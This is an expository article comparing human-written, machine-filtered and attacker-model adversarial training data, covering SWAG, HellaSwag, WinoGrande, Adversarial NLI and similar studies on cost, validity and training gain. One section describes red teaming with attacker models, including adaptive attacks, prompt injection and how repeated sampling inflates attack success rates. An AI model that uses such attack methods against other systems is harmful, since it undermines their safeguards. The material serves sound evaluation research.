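# Model-generated and human-written adversarial training data compared on cost and quality

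## Hard examples, who writes them, and how they are compared

An adversarial example is an input written or chosen because a particular model, called the target model, handles it wrongly while a competent person would not. Adversarial training adds such inputs, with the correct answers, to a model's training data so that the model stops making those mistakes. The inputs can come from people, from programs that generate and filter candidates, or from language models that attack other models.

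Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, gave a reading-comprehension model called BiDAF a paragraph that mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. BiDAF answered correctly. When they added a sentence at the end about a quarterback named Jeff Dean who wore the number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean, although a person can see that the sentence concerns another man and another game. With one such sentence in each paragraph, the model's average score fell from 80 to 47, on a scale where 100 means full word overlap with the correct answer. Human readers' scores fell from 93 to 89.

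BiDAF is long obsolete, but the reason for its mistake still matters. It favoured sentences that shared words with the question, which usually works on ordinary questions.

### Shortcuts in ordinary data

The clearest evidence that models learn such habits from ordinary data comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. To build a large collection called SNLI, researchers showed crowdworkers (people who do paid tasks on an online platform) a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the classifier should have done little better than always guessing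 the most common label, which is right 34% of the time. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts.

The crowdworkers often used "nobody" or "never" to contradict a caption, replaced "dog" with "animal" to write something certainly true, and added an adjective or a purpose to write something merely possible. The merely possible sentences also tended to be long, and the certainly true ones short. Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, whose worked example turned two dogs in a field into animals outdoors. Patterns that let a model guess the label without doing the task are called annotation shortcuts (the research literature mostly calls them artifacts). They inflate the scores of models that learn them. A strong system of the time scored 93% on the SNLI test items whose label could be guessed from the hypothesis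 alone, and 73% on the rest. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody" and "never" among the cues that a hypothesis-only model still picks up from SNLI.

Adding new examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer helps in principle, and this is much of the reason developers want adversarial data. Deleting the easy items does not solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that if a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", then "no" becomes a sign of the other two labels.

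Chat assistants have a similar problem. Developers often train a reward model on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, then use the model's scores to train the assistant. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses appear too often among the preferred ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that when only one of two responses used a list, annotators chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. The researchers also rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness. On these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Further training on machine-written pairs in which the exaggerated response counted as the worse one reduced that to 32.5%, a modest improvement.

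Having a language model write the examples does not by itself remove shortcuts. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. A classifier given only the hypotheses reached between 86% and 96% accuracy on the machine-written sets, compared with 72% on the human-written one. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its contradictions. These instructions did not ask for examples that would fool a model, as adversarial collection does.

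### Three sources of adversarial examples

When people write with a model in the loop, they see the target model's answer at once and try again until it fails. In *Beat the AI*, a reading comprehension study by Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), a crowdworker reads a passage, writes a question and highlights the answer. The question counts as a success only if the model's answer overlaps too little with the highlighted words, and other people then try to answer a sample of the successful questions. For *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) recruited trivia players and showed them which words had most influenced the model's guess. Writers who watch the model fail can follow up a weakness nobody had listed in advance, but this takes a lot of human time, and more as the target improves.

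Generate-and-filter programs produce many candidates and use a model to remove the easy ones. In adversarial filtering, the best-known form, that model is a classifier, and the program keeps the machine-written items that the classifier cannot tell from real ones. Bartolo and colleagues separate this from writing with a model in the loop because the screening usually happens after the items exist, so no writer learns from the result. The label "automatic" can mislead, because people also worked on examples such as the football sentence. A program used rules to alter the question, attached a false answer and turned the result into a statement. Crowdworkers then repaired the grammar and threw out sentences that contradicted the correct answer. In the main version of the test, the program tried the remaining sentences on the target model and kept the one that hurt its performance most. The fall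 from 80 to 47 comes from a milder version, which added one of the remaining sentences at random.

An attacker model is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make another model behave badly to find and fix the failures. The attacker writes an input, the target responds, and a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) decides whether the attack succeeded. An adaptive attacker revises its attempts after seeing the target's response, while a static attack is an old one reused unchanged against a new model. The goal may be a harmful answer, a wrong answer, or obedience to a prompt injection, which is text planted in material the model reads so that it follows someone else's instructions. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), language models tried to write questions that they could answer and their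 rivals could not, under a rule that the questions differ enough from one another.

Human and model sources overlap in practice. Synthetic adversarial data are adversarial examples produced by a generative model, but the model often imitates human-written examples, and people often check its output.

### Data for training and data for testing

A developer can use the same adversarial examples to test a model or to train it, but the requirements differ. A test item needs a correct answer key, because a wrong key penalises a model for answering correctly. A test also needs to be fair between models, and a set written to fool one model is bound to be hard for that model. The target models in Bartolo and colleagues' work scored zero exact matches on the sets written against them, but when one was retrained on the same data from a different random start, it got almost a fifth of the questions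 right. Test sets also become outdated, and Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a score for tracking whether a set still holds questions that people answer well and models do not.

Training data can tolerate a few bad labels, but the model must learn something from the data that carries over to inputs it has not seen. A high failure rate on the examples does not guarantee that. When Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with thousands of their machine-made distracting sentences, its score under the attack rose from 35 to 70. They then changed the attack slightly, putting the extra sentence at the start of the paragraph and using different false answers. The retrained model scored 39 on this version, against 34 for the original model. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the specific false answers used in training, such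 as "Jeff Dean". This is why it is important to use an out-of-domain test, one whose items come from a different source than the training data.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform for writing examples against live models. Kiela and colleagues also thought that having a model in the loop was obviously valuable for evaluation but less clearly so for training. They advised mixing adversarial data with ordinary data and testing on both.

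### Five measures

The crudest measure is the attack success rate, which is how often examples fool the target model. It depends heavily on what one counts. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training models to rank conflicting instructions, paid attackers beat one model on 36% of tasks but on only 1.5% of attempts, because they averaged 33 attempts per task. For human-written inputs, the more careful measure is the validated error rate, the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong and a checker confirms as fair.

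That confirmation is the second measure, validity. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to test models on questions that are easy for people. They assembled 315 groups of related questions, each of which at least one current model had got wrong. In 64 of the groups, fewer than three of four people could solve the lead question. An audit for ambiguity, wrong answer keys, grading problems and unfaithful variants removed another 115, which left 136. Well over half of the apparent model failures were therefore unusable for a fair test, even though the team had written every lead question to be simple. Machine-made changes to long texts can yield a far smaller valid share. When Wallace and colleagues ran an automatic paraphraser on trivia questions, 3% of the results were valid.

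Variety is the number of different mistakes a set covers. The fooling rate doesn't measure it, because a thousand examples that all expose the same weakness have the same fooling rate as a thousand that each expose a different one. Training gain is the improvement over a model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, and it should account for any loss on ordinary inputs. Cost must include failed attempts and checking as well as the examples that are kept.

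The following table uses invented figures to show how these measures can diverge. Each source makes 10,000 attempts, and the gain is how much a model's score on an out-of-domain test improves after training on 500 valid examples.

| Source (invented figures) | Attempts that fool the target | Valid among those | Kinds of mistake | Training gain | Cost per valid example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a model in the loop | 3,000 | 2,700 | 40 | 4 points | $2.00 |
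| Generate-and-filter program | 1,000 | 600 | 15 | 2 points | $0.50 |
| Attacker model | 7,000 | 4,900 | 6 | 1 point | $0.10 |

The attacker model has by far the best fooling rate and cost, but the least variety and the smallest training gain. The program's fooling rate is only 10% before filtering, but would be 100% afterward, because the filter keeps only the successes. The gain column compares equal numbers of examples, so it doesn't settle which source to buy from. For $1,000, a developer gets 500 examples from people or 10,000 from the attacker model. The additional 9,500 will help the model being trained only if they contain more than the same six mistakes. Which source is better depends on the measure and on what the comparison holds fixed.

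### What each kind of study can establish

Only a training experiment can show that adversarial data improve a model. A good experiment trains two copies of the same model on equally sized datasets from different sources, then tests both on examples from neither source. The result applies only to the model and task tested.

A comparison of attacks can show that the target model fails, but not whether training on those attacks would fix it. Its ranking of the attackers can also be unreliable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own method and 31% for a rival. Huang and colleagues' method sampled 392 responses to each request and sent the most promising one to the judge, while the rival got a single response. If a request succeeds with probability p on one try,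 it succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and k = 392, that probability is 98%, so repeated sampling alone could produce most of such a gap.

The judge can also distort a ranking, even when it is equally accurate on both models. Suppose 50 of 100 attacks succeed against each of two models. On the first model's outputs, the judge correctly labels 45 of the successes but also counts 15 failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 60%. On the second, it correctly labels 38 successes and counts 8 failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. The judge is right 80 times out of 100 in both cases, but the first model looks easier to break. Chouldechova and colleagues make an exception for red teaming meant to show that a weakness exists, since a single confirmed break is enough to show that, whatever the rate.

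In competitions, people or automated systems attack the same targets for prizes or rank. The results reflect both skill and effort, because a winner may have had better ideas or may have spent more hours and made more attempts. Effort can change even within one exercise on fixed terms. In *IH-Challenge*, the paid attackers, who earned a bonus for successful attacks, made 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the version given the new training.

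## Benchmarks built by machine generation and filtering

Adversarial filtering began as a remedy for annotation shortcuts. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built *SWAG*, a large multiple-choice test of common sense. Wrong answers written by people would probably have had the same giveaway patterns as SNLI, so they had a language model write them and used classifiers to remove the ones that looked machine-written.

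Each SWAG question gives one caption from a video and the first few words of the next caption, then offers four possible endings. In most questions, the right answer is the real caption's ending. The captions describe YouTube clips and films, so the researchers knew the real ending was physically possible.

### How adversarial filtering works

1. Cut the second caption in two after its subject. What follows is the real ending.
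2. Have a language model write 1,023 different false endings for the item. Nine are in play at any time, and the others wait in reserve.
3. Split all the items at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
4. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from false ones.
5. In the test part, find the false endings that the classifier scores below the real one. For each item, replace two of these easy endings with reserve endings that fool the classifier.
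6. Go back to step 3 with a new split and a new classifier. Stop when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.
7. Have people remove false endings that are in fact plausible.

Repeated random splits ensure that each classifier is tested on items it did not train on. It can therefore succeed only by using patterns that run through the whole dataset, which are the patterns the researchers wanted to remove. In SWAG, the classifier combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as the length of an ending, how predictable its words were and which common words it contained. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

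The following table shows two rounds of filtering on one published SWAG item, whose context is "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She ...". To keep the example short, the table uses three false endings instead of nine, and the program replaces one per round. The scores and the two discarded endings are invented. A higher score means that the classifier rates the ending as more likely to be real.

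| Ending | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| nervously sets her fingers on the keys (real) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| smiles with someone as the music plays | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| plays the piano on the piano on the piano | 0.10, thrown out | |
| sits | 0.72 | 0.20, thrown out |
| is in the crowd, watching the dancers | 0.80, brought in | 0.70 |
| sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll | in reserve | 0.75, brought in |

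In round 1, the classifier has learned that machine-written endings often repeat themselves, so it gives the repetitive ending a low score and the program replaces it. The one-word ending survives because this classifier gives little weight to length. The program makes similar replacements in other items until repetition is rare across the dataset, so later classifiers have to rely on other clues. By round 2 (the next time this item lands in the test part, on average five splits later), the classifier relies on length, and the program replaces the one-word ending. The three false endings that remain are the published ones. A person can still see that the woman will probably start to play.

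The filter measures whether an ending looks machine-written, not whether it is false, so some of the endings that pass are good ones. A crowdworker then saw the real ending mixed with five machine-written endings that had passed the filter, marked each of the six as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best two. After the first 1,000 examples, one worker checked each item. Workers marked a third of the machine-written endings as likely. They put the real ending in their top two 73.7% of the time, and the researchers built questions from those cases. When a worker ranked a machine-written ending first and the real one second, the researchers could add a training question with the machine-written ending as the right answer. About 25,600 of SWAG's 113,557 questions contain only machine-written endings.

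The finished dataset cost $23,000. Five people voting on each question got 88% of a sample right, while the best model got 59.2% on the test set.

### BERT and the rebuilt dataset

Within months, Google's language model BERT scored over 86% on SWAG. To find out how, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, removed the context and left only the four endings. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 74.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the endings alone accounted for about four-fifths of BERT's advantage over guessing. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, BERT still scored 60.4%, more than the best model at SWAG's release had scored with the full question. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, ran their own test of BERT and got similar results, with 70.0% from the endings alone and 80.9% with the context. They also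 noticed repeated words in the machine-written endings that had passed the filter.

Zellers and colleagues tested whether a stronger classifier would fix the problem by using BERT to filter endings from SWAG's original generator. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however long the filtering ran. Filtering can only select from what the generator has written, and the original generator's endings were so recognisable that the pool of candidates held too few convincing ones. With endings from GPT, a stronger language model that OpenAI had released in 2018, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

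HellaSwag therefore used GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the filter. It kept the YouTube captions, dropped the film descriptions and added how-to passages from WikiHow. After filtering, BERT picked the real WikiHow ending about 35% of the time when the endings were one sentence long, 40% at two sentences and 50% at three. Longer endings give the generator more chances to make a mistake that a classifier can detect.

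Longer endings also give people more chances to spot the false ones. Before any human checking, people picked the real ending 93.5% of the time for WikiHow passages with two-sentence endings, but only 60% of the time for video captions, whose endings were about a third as long. Many of the supposedly false caption endings were good ones. Over several rounds, crowdworkers identified false endings that seemed realistic and the researchers replaced them, which raised human accuracy on the captions to 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose during the checking, so some of the earlier difficulty presumably came from unfair items.

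The final dataset has 70,000 questions. People scored 95.6% and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. The ESIM+ELMo model, which had led on SWAG with 59%, fell to 33%.

Zellers and colleagues also trained BERT-Large on SWAG and tested it on HellaSwag. Both datasets ask which ending comes next, but BERT scored only 34.6% overall and 28% on the WikiHow questions, barely better than guessing. It had mostly learned to recognise the style of SWAG's generator. Jia and Liang had the same problem when they retrained BiDAF on their distracting sentences.

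### Why filtered datasets age

The difficulty of such a dataset depends on the generator, the filter and the model being tested. In one experiment, Zellers and colleagues filtered WikiHow endings with BERT-Base and tested BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters. BERT-Large scored 63% because it could detect patterns that the smaller filter had missed. Any dataset filtered this way should become easier as models improve, even if nobody trains on its test questions.

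The researchers expected this and planned to build a new version with the best available generator and filter whenever models solved the old one. They also saw that this method works only while generators write text that people find absurd but classifiers fail to flag. The 60% human accuracy on short captions suggests that GPT was already close to that limit in 2019. A 2026 language model would probably continue most captions sensibly, leaving few false endings to keep.

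The HellaSwag paper extended the trend of existing models to estimate that, unless methods improved, reaching human accuracy on the benchmark would take a billion hours of computing on a fast graphics card of the time, or over 100,000 years. Methods then improved, and developers also used far more computing power. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025), an audit first released as *What the HellaSwag?*, measured 92% accuracy for Qwen 2.5, a freely downloadable model with 32 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than Qwen 2.5, so HellaSwag is now of little use for telling them apart, though developers of smaller models still report their scores on it.

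### Faulty items in HellaSwag

A high score on HellaSwag may not mean much, because many of its questions are faulty. Chizhov and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash review all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, which developers usually use for testing.

| Fault | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Grammar errors or typos in the question | 30.9% |
| Grammar errors or typos in the right answer | 24.1% |
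| Grammar errors or typos in at least one wrong answer | 68.6% |
| At least one wrong answer that is nonsense on its own | 85.1% |
| More than one good answer | 8.0% |
| Right answer makes no sense in context | 3.2% |

One wrong answer recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats for a car. Such endings are among the answer choices because BERT could not reliably tell them from real ones in 2019. They make the question easier for a newer model. Errors in the question or in the right answer make it harder without testing common sense.

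The 85.1% is the least certain of these figures. On a sample of 100 questions, two people judged whether a wrong answer was nonsense, and they agreed only 40% of the time. Gemini agreed with one of them 79% of the time and with the other 47%. Agreement about grammar was higher, between 69% and 86%.

In the audit's other main test, which does not depend on anyone's judgement, Chizhov and colleagues removed the question and left the four endings, as others had done with SWAG. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. Qwen 2.5's accuracy fell from 92% to about 70%. All ten models answered the same 18% of the questions correctly without seeing them. Memorisation is unlikely to explain these results, because many of the unchanged answers were wrong.

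These results are close to BERT's 74.8% on SWAG's endings alone. The stronger generator and filter kept the models of 2019 from using the shortcut, but it remained in the data and later models could use it. Qwen 2.5 still gains 22 points from reading the question, which shows some understanding of the situation, and the auditors accept that HellaSwag can still help rank models when developers use it alongside other tests.

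### Filtering questions that people wrote

Many of these faults come from the generator, and one way to avoid them is to have people write the questions instead. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) did this and used a program only to discard the easy ones.

The questions imitate the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test of 273 expert-written problems about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 questions in such pairs, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Three other workers then tried each question, and about 53,000 of the questions passed.

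The filtering program, AFLite, works on these finished questions:

1. Train a language model called RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of the questions, then discard those questions.
2. Use RoBERTa to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into a list of numbers (an embedding) that represents its content.
3. Train 64 very simple classifiers to predict the right answer from these numbers, each on a different random sample of 10,000 questions.
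4. Give each question a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as the scores are at least 0.75.
6. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions qualify for removal.

AFLite kept 12,282 questions. In one pair it flagged, William could only climb beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones because "he" was very weak (or, in the other version, very strong). A model can work out who "he" is by matching the negative word "weak" with the negative description "could only climb beginner walls", without reasoning about climbing. A simpler filter based on word counts removed much less of this pattern.

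People scored 94.0% on the filtered test and RoBERTa scored 79.1%. RoBERTa had trained on about 41,000 questions, including 31,000 that AFLite had removed from the main dataset as too easy. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it on only the 9,248 training questions that passed the filter, it did no better than guessing. With 10,234 questions from the full collection, most of them easy, it reached 74.7%.

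The two training sets were nearly the same size, but the one with only hard questions was useless for training. BERT also did no better than guessing after training on the filtered questions alone. This is partly because AFLite removes questions until classifiers trained on one part of the data struggle to predict the rest. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites later work in which models trained on AFLite-filtered data did better on out-of-domain tests. Still, the WinoGrande result supports Kiela and colleagues' advice to mix adversarial data with ordinary data.

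WinoGrande has stayed difficult for models longer than SWAG did. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) gives 91.2% for UNICORN, then first in the public ranking, while *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4, which saw only a few example questions. Chizhov and colleagues found that models could not answer WinoGrande questions when the sentence was removed, although this is partly because the single-word answer options offer few clues.

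The filter also weakened the benchmark by breaking up many of the question pairs. Pairing kept a model from benefiting if it always preferred the trophy, because it would get exactly one question of the pair right. AFLite evaluates each question separately and often removes only one of the two. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the questions left after filtering have no partner, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* puts the share at just over half. The latter also objects that many of the remaining sentences break the rules for a proper Winograd problem.

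### Whether the filter is unfair to its own model

A filter keeps the questions that are difficult for its own model, which may put that model at a disadvantage on the resulting test. Phang and colleagues examined this with 18 language models and four existing datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. They adapted AFLite to filter only the test questions and ran it once with each model as the filter. They also trained each model on the ordinary training data and scored it on every filtered test.

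Stronger filters generally made the tests harder for all the models, including those not used as the filter. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test, but none scored above 45% on the questions left by the strongest filter. Guessing would give about 33%.

The rankings were less reliable. Almost every model fell several places on a test set it had been used to filter, and none rose. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next. Phang and colleagues note that some change in rank is expected, because a few questions can alter the order when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. They saw signs that two datasets written by people with a model in the loop also put that model at a disadvantage.

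HellaSwag is an apparent exception because BERT-Large scored highest despite being the filter, but few strong models were compared with it. The next best was GPT, which scored 41.7% and had generated the false endings. A model may well assign high probability to its own sentences, so GPT could have been at a disadvantage too.

Phang and colleagues also looked at which questions survived filtering. Five crowdworkers had labelled each test question in SNLI and MultiNLI, and stronger filters kept more of the questions on which the five disagreed. Some of these questions may be difficult, while others may be ambiguous or mislabelled, and the study could not separate them. A filter can therefore keep a dataset's mistakes along with its hard questions, so human checking is more useful after filtering than before. WinoGrande's human checking came before filtering, although people scored 94% on the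 filtered test, which suggests that few bad questions got through.

Filtering with several models together might spread the disadvantage among them, but it would cost more and still favour disputed questions. Phang and colleagues advise developers to test a wide range of models on a filtered dataset and not to judge its difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it.

### Selection by failure in 2026

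*Humanity's First Exam* uses questions written by people and filtered by a panel of models. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five current models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of each question, for instance with different names or a rearranged picture, and applied the same rule with two more models on the panel. After human checks, 136 groups of four related questions remained, 544 in all.

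The failure rule can let in questions that the models usually answer correctly. If each of the five models answers a certain question correctly 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 tries succeed is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the question has a 64% chance of getting in. The exam probably includes some questions that the panel usually answered correctly, which may help to explain why the five best models got between 96% and 98% of the questions right on a single try by November 2026. The researchers had finished writing in July, and 16 of the 18 ranked models came out after that, so the exam mostly avoids testing models on their own failures, although all 18 come from the three companies whose models were on the panel.

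The exam's main measure is stricter. A model gets four tries at each of the four questions in a group, and all 16 answers must be right. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, the fifth-best scored 80.5%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%. About half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right in six tries, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes. An ordinary accuracy score would have shown much smaller differences among the leading models.

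The selection also affected what the exam covers. Kelly and colleagues planned 23 kinds of task, but three, including date arithmetic, had no questions left after the checks. In the final set, 58% of the questions include an image, and misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers. By contrast, people did best on images in the original questions and worst on arithmetic and step-by-step rules. The researchers warn that the exam measures performance on tasks chosen to expose weaknesses, not on a typical sample of everyday requests.

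One person working without a calculator or other tools got 90.8% of the final lead questions right, below the best models' scores on the whole set. Kelly and colleagues attributed all the errors to slips, not unclear questions. They did not have anyone answer the same questions repeatedly, so nobody knows how often a person would get all 16 answers right.

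## Trials of human-written adversarial training data

Filtered benchmarks serve mainly as tests, but people who write examples with a model in the loop can also produce training data. Machine-written adversarial data has to match the results of training on theirs. In the main trials, which date from 2019 to 2021, training on human-written adversarial data helped models on other adversarial tests, but the results conflicted on whether it helped with anything else.

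### A randomised comparison

Adversarial and ordinary datasets usually differ in their workers, passages and instructions, not only in whether the writers tried to fool a model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed most of these differences by assigning crowdworkers to groups at random. Of the 984 people who took part, 741 wrote questions. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a similar model from 2020), and a third wrote questions without seeing a model. All three groups worked from the same pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. They wrote five questions per passage and highlighted the answers, and the adversarial groups earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model. The three groups wrote over 150,000 questions in total.

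The researchers then built three matched training sets. For each passage, the "fooled" set received the questions that had fooled BERT. The "random" set received the same number of questions, drawn at random from all five written about that passage, and the ordinary set received the same number of the third group's questions about it. The researchers left out passages on which BERT had answered every question correctly. Each set had about 11,300 training questions, and three similar sets built around ELECTRA had about 14,600 each. The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set.

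Training on adversarial questions usually improved models' scores on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa trained on the questions that fooled BERT gave exactly the right answer to 22%, 30% and 46% of the questions in the three test sets from *Beat the AI*, compared with 13%, 20% and 40% after training on ordinary questions. The benefit was less consistent for the other two models, and ELECTRA did not improve when trained on the questions written to fool it.

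Kaushik and colleagues also used twelve out-of-domain tests, covering material such as biomedical articles, news, trivia and school textbooks. The table below gives the average share of exactly right answers across the twelve tests after training on each of the three sets built around BERT.

| Model trained | "Fooled" set | "Random" set | Ordinary set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.4% | 30.2% | 33.2% |
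| RoBERTa | 38.0% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| ELECTRA | 29.5% | 34.5% | 35.9% |

Training on ordinary questions gave every model its best average score. RoBERTa scored higher after training on them than on the "fooled" set in eleven of the twelve tests. The exception was DROP, which its makers had also collected adversarially.

The "fooled" set also did poorly when mixed with existing data. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the twelve tests after training only on the 23,100 existing ordinary questions. Adding the new ordinary set raised this average to 47.7% and adding the "random" set raised it to 47.0%, but adding the "fooled" set lowered it to 42.2%.

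### Why the successful attacks taught less

The "random" set did better than the "fooled" set on the out-of-domain tests and kept the "fooled" set's advantage on adversarial ones. RoBERTa trained on it scored 21%, 31% and 48% on the *Beat the AI* tests, almost the same as with the "fooled" set. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Someone trying to beat a model writes a different kind of question, and most of the benefit on adversarial tests seems to come from that difference.

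Selecting only the questions that fooled BERT distorts the mix of question types. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 103 in the "random" set and 50 in the "fooled" set. Questions beginning with "who" also became rarer, while "what" questions rose from 416 to 492 to 587 across the same three sets. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so workers seeking a bonus learned to avoid them. Training on the "fooled" set therefore gives a model few examples of some very common types of question.

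This distortion can grow as the target model gets stronger. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions written to fool the weaker BiDAF model, then tested them on SQuAD, a standard set of ordinary reading comprehension questions. The models scored only two to three points lower than when they were trained on SQuAD itself. The drop was larger when the training questions had been written to fool BERT or RoBERTa.

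Wrong answer keys are another likely cause, although Kaushik and colleagues did not test this. If a worker highlights the wrong answer and the model gives the right one, the question counts as having fooled the model, so mistakes collect in the "fooled" set. The researchers had other people check only about a fifth of the questions. They discarded all the work of anyone who made too many errors, but many individual mistakes could have remained.

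### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) gives some idea of how many apparent successes are mistakes. It describes a large inference dataset that people wrote over three rounds. A worker saw a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misjudge. Workers had up to five tries in the first round and ten in the later ones. Two other people checked each hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then trained a new target model on the results and started again.

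In the first round, workers tried to fool BERT. In the second and third, they faced several RoBERTa models in random order, so that they could not exploit the quirks of just one. The validated error rate fell from 18% in the first round to 8% in the second, and was 9% in the third, when the researchers added passages from news, fiction and court transcripts. Over the three rounds, the models' labels differed from the writer's on 18.5% of the hypotheses, but the checkers confirmed only about half of these, or 9.5% of all hypotheses, as real errors.

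Training on the data made RoBERTa much better at the adversarial tests, where guessing gives 33%:

| RoBERTa's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| Ordinary data plus all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |

The second row has about 163,000 more training examples than the first, so part of the gain could have come from the extra data. To control for this, Nie and colleagues replaced some of the SNLI and MultiNLI data with adversarial examples, keeping the total size the same. Development-set accuracy rose from 48% to 73% in round one, from 25% to 42% in round two and from 31% to 41% in round three. Accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

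The researchers concluded that adversarial data are more efficient than ordinary data. This was clearly true on the adversarial tests, but on the ordinary tests the swap did no harm and brought almost no benefit. That is still a better result than the "fooled" set gave, perhaps partly because the training data also included hypotheses that the model had judged correctly.

Nie and colleagues also used stress tests that other researchers had designed to probe particular weaknesses. After training on the adversarial data, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 62% to 81% on numerical reasoning and by four or five points on antonyms. Its accuracy barely changed on tests of negation and misleading word overlap. The writers had often attacked numerical reasoning, where RoBERTa improved most. In samples that an expert labelled, 38% of the first round's successful attacks and 32% of the second's involved numbers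 or quantities.

The new data still contained annotation shortcuts. A RoBERTa model trained and tested on only the hypotheses scored 46% on the second round's test and 43% on the third's. The full model, which was also given the passages, scored less than three points higher. Nie and colleagues took the small gap as a sign of how hard the tests were for the models of the time.

One of their findings appears to contradict Kaushik and colleagues. In training sets of equal size, confirmed failures helped the model far more than unchecked examples, which in the later rounds did not improve its results on the adversarial tests. But those tests consist entirely of confirmed failures, so a model trained on the same kind of data has an advantage. The checking also removed many of the wrong labels that probably weakened the "fooled" set.

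### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kiela and colleagues hoped that repeated rounds would start a "virtuous cycle", in which human attacks improve the model and people then have to find new weaknesses in the improved model. The randomised study could not test this, because the people writing its examples faced a model that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds to test whether the cycle works.

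The researchers kept the task small to make this practical. Crowdworkers wrote hypotheses about ten paragraphs from old books, and the model had to decide only whether each hypothesis followed from its paragraph. One group wrote without a model, a second faced a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third faced one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round. At least three other people labelled each hypothesis, and the researchers threw out any with substantial disagreement. This left between 6,900 and 7,700 hypotheses per group, with the fewest in the group that faced the retrained model.

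For the main test, the researchers and five colleagues wrote about 1,000 further hypotheses on the same paragraphs without a model in the loop, so the test was difficult but not adversarial. Crowdworkers got 93.2% of it right.

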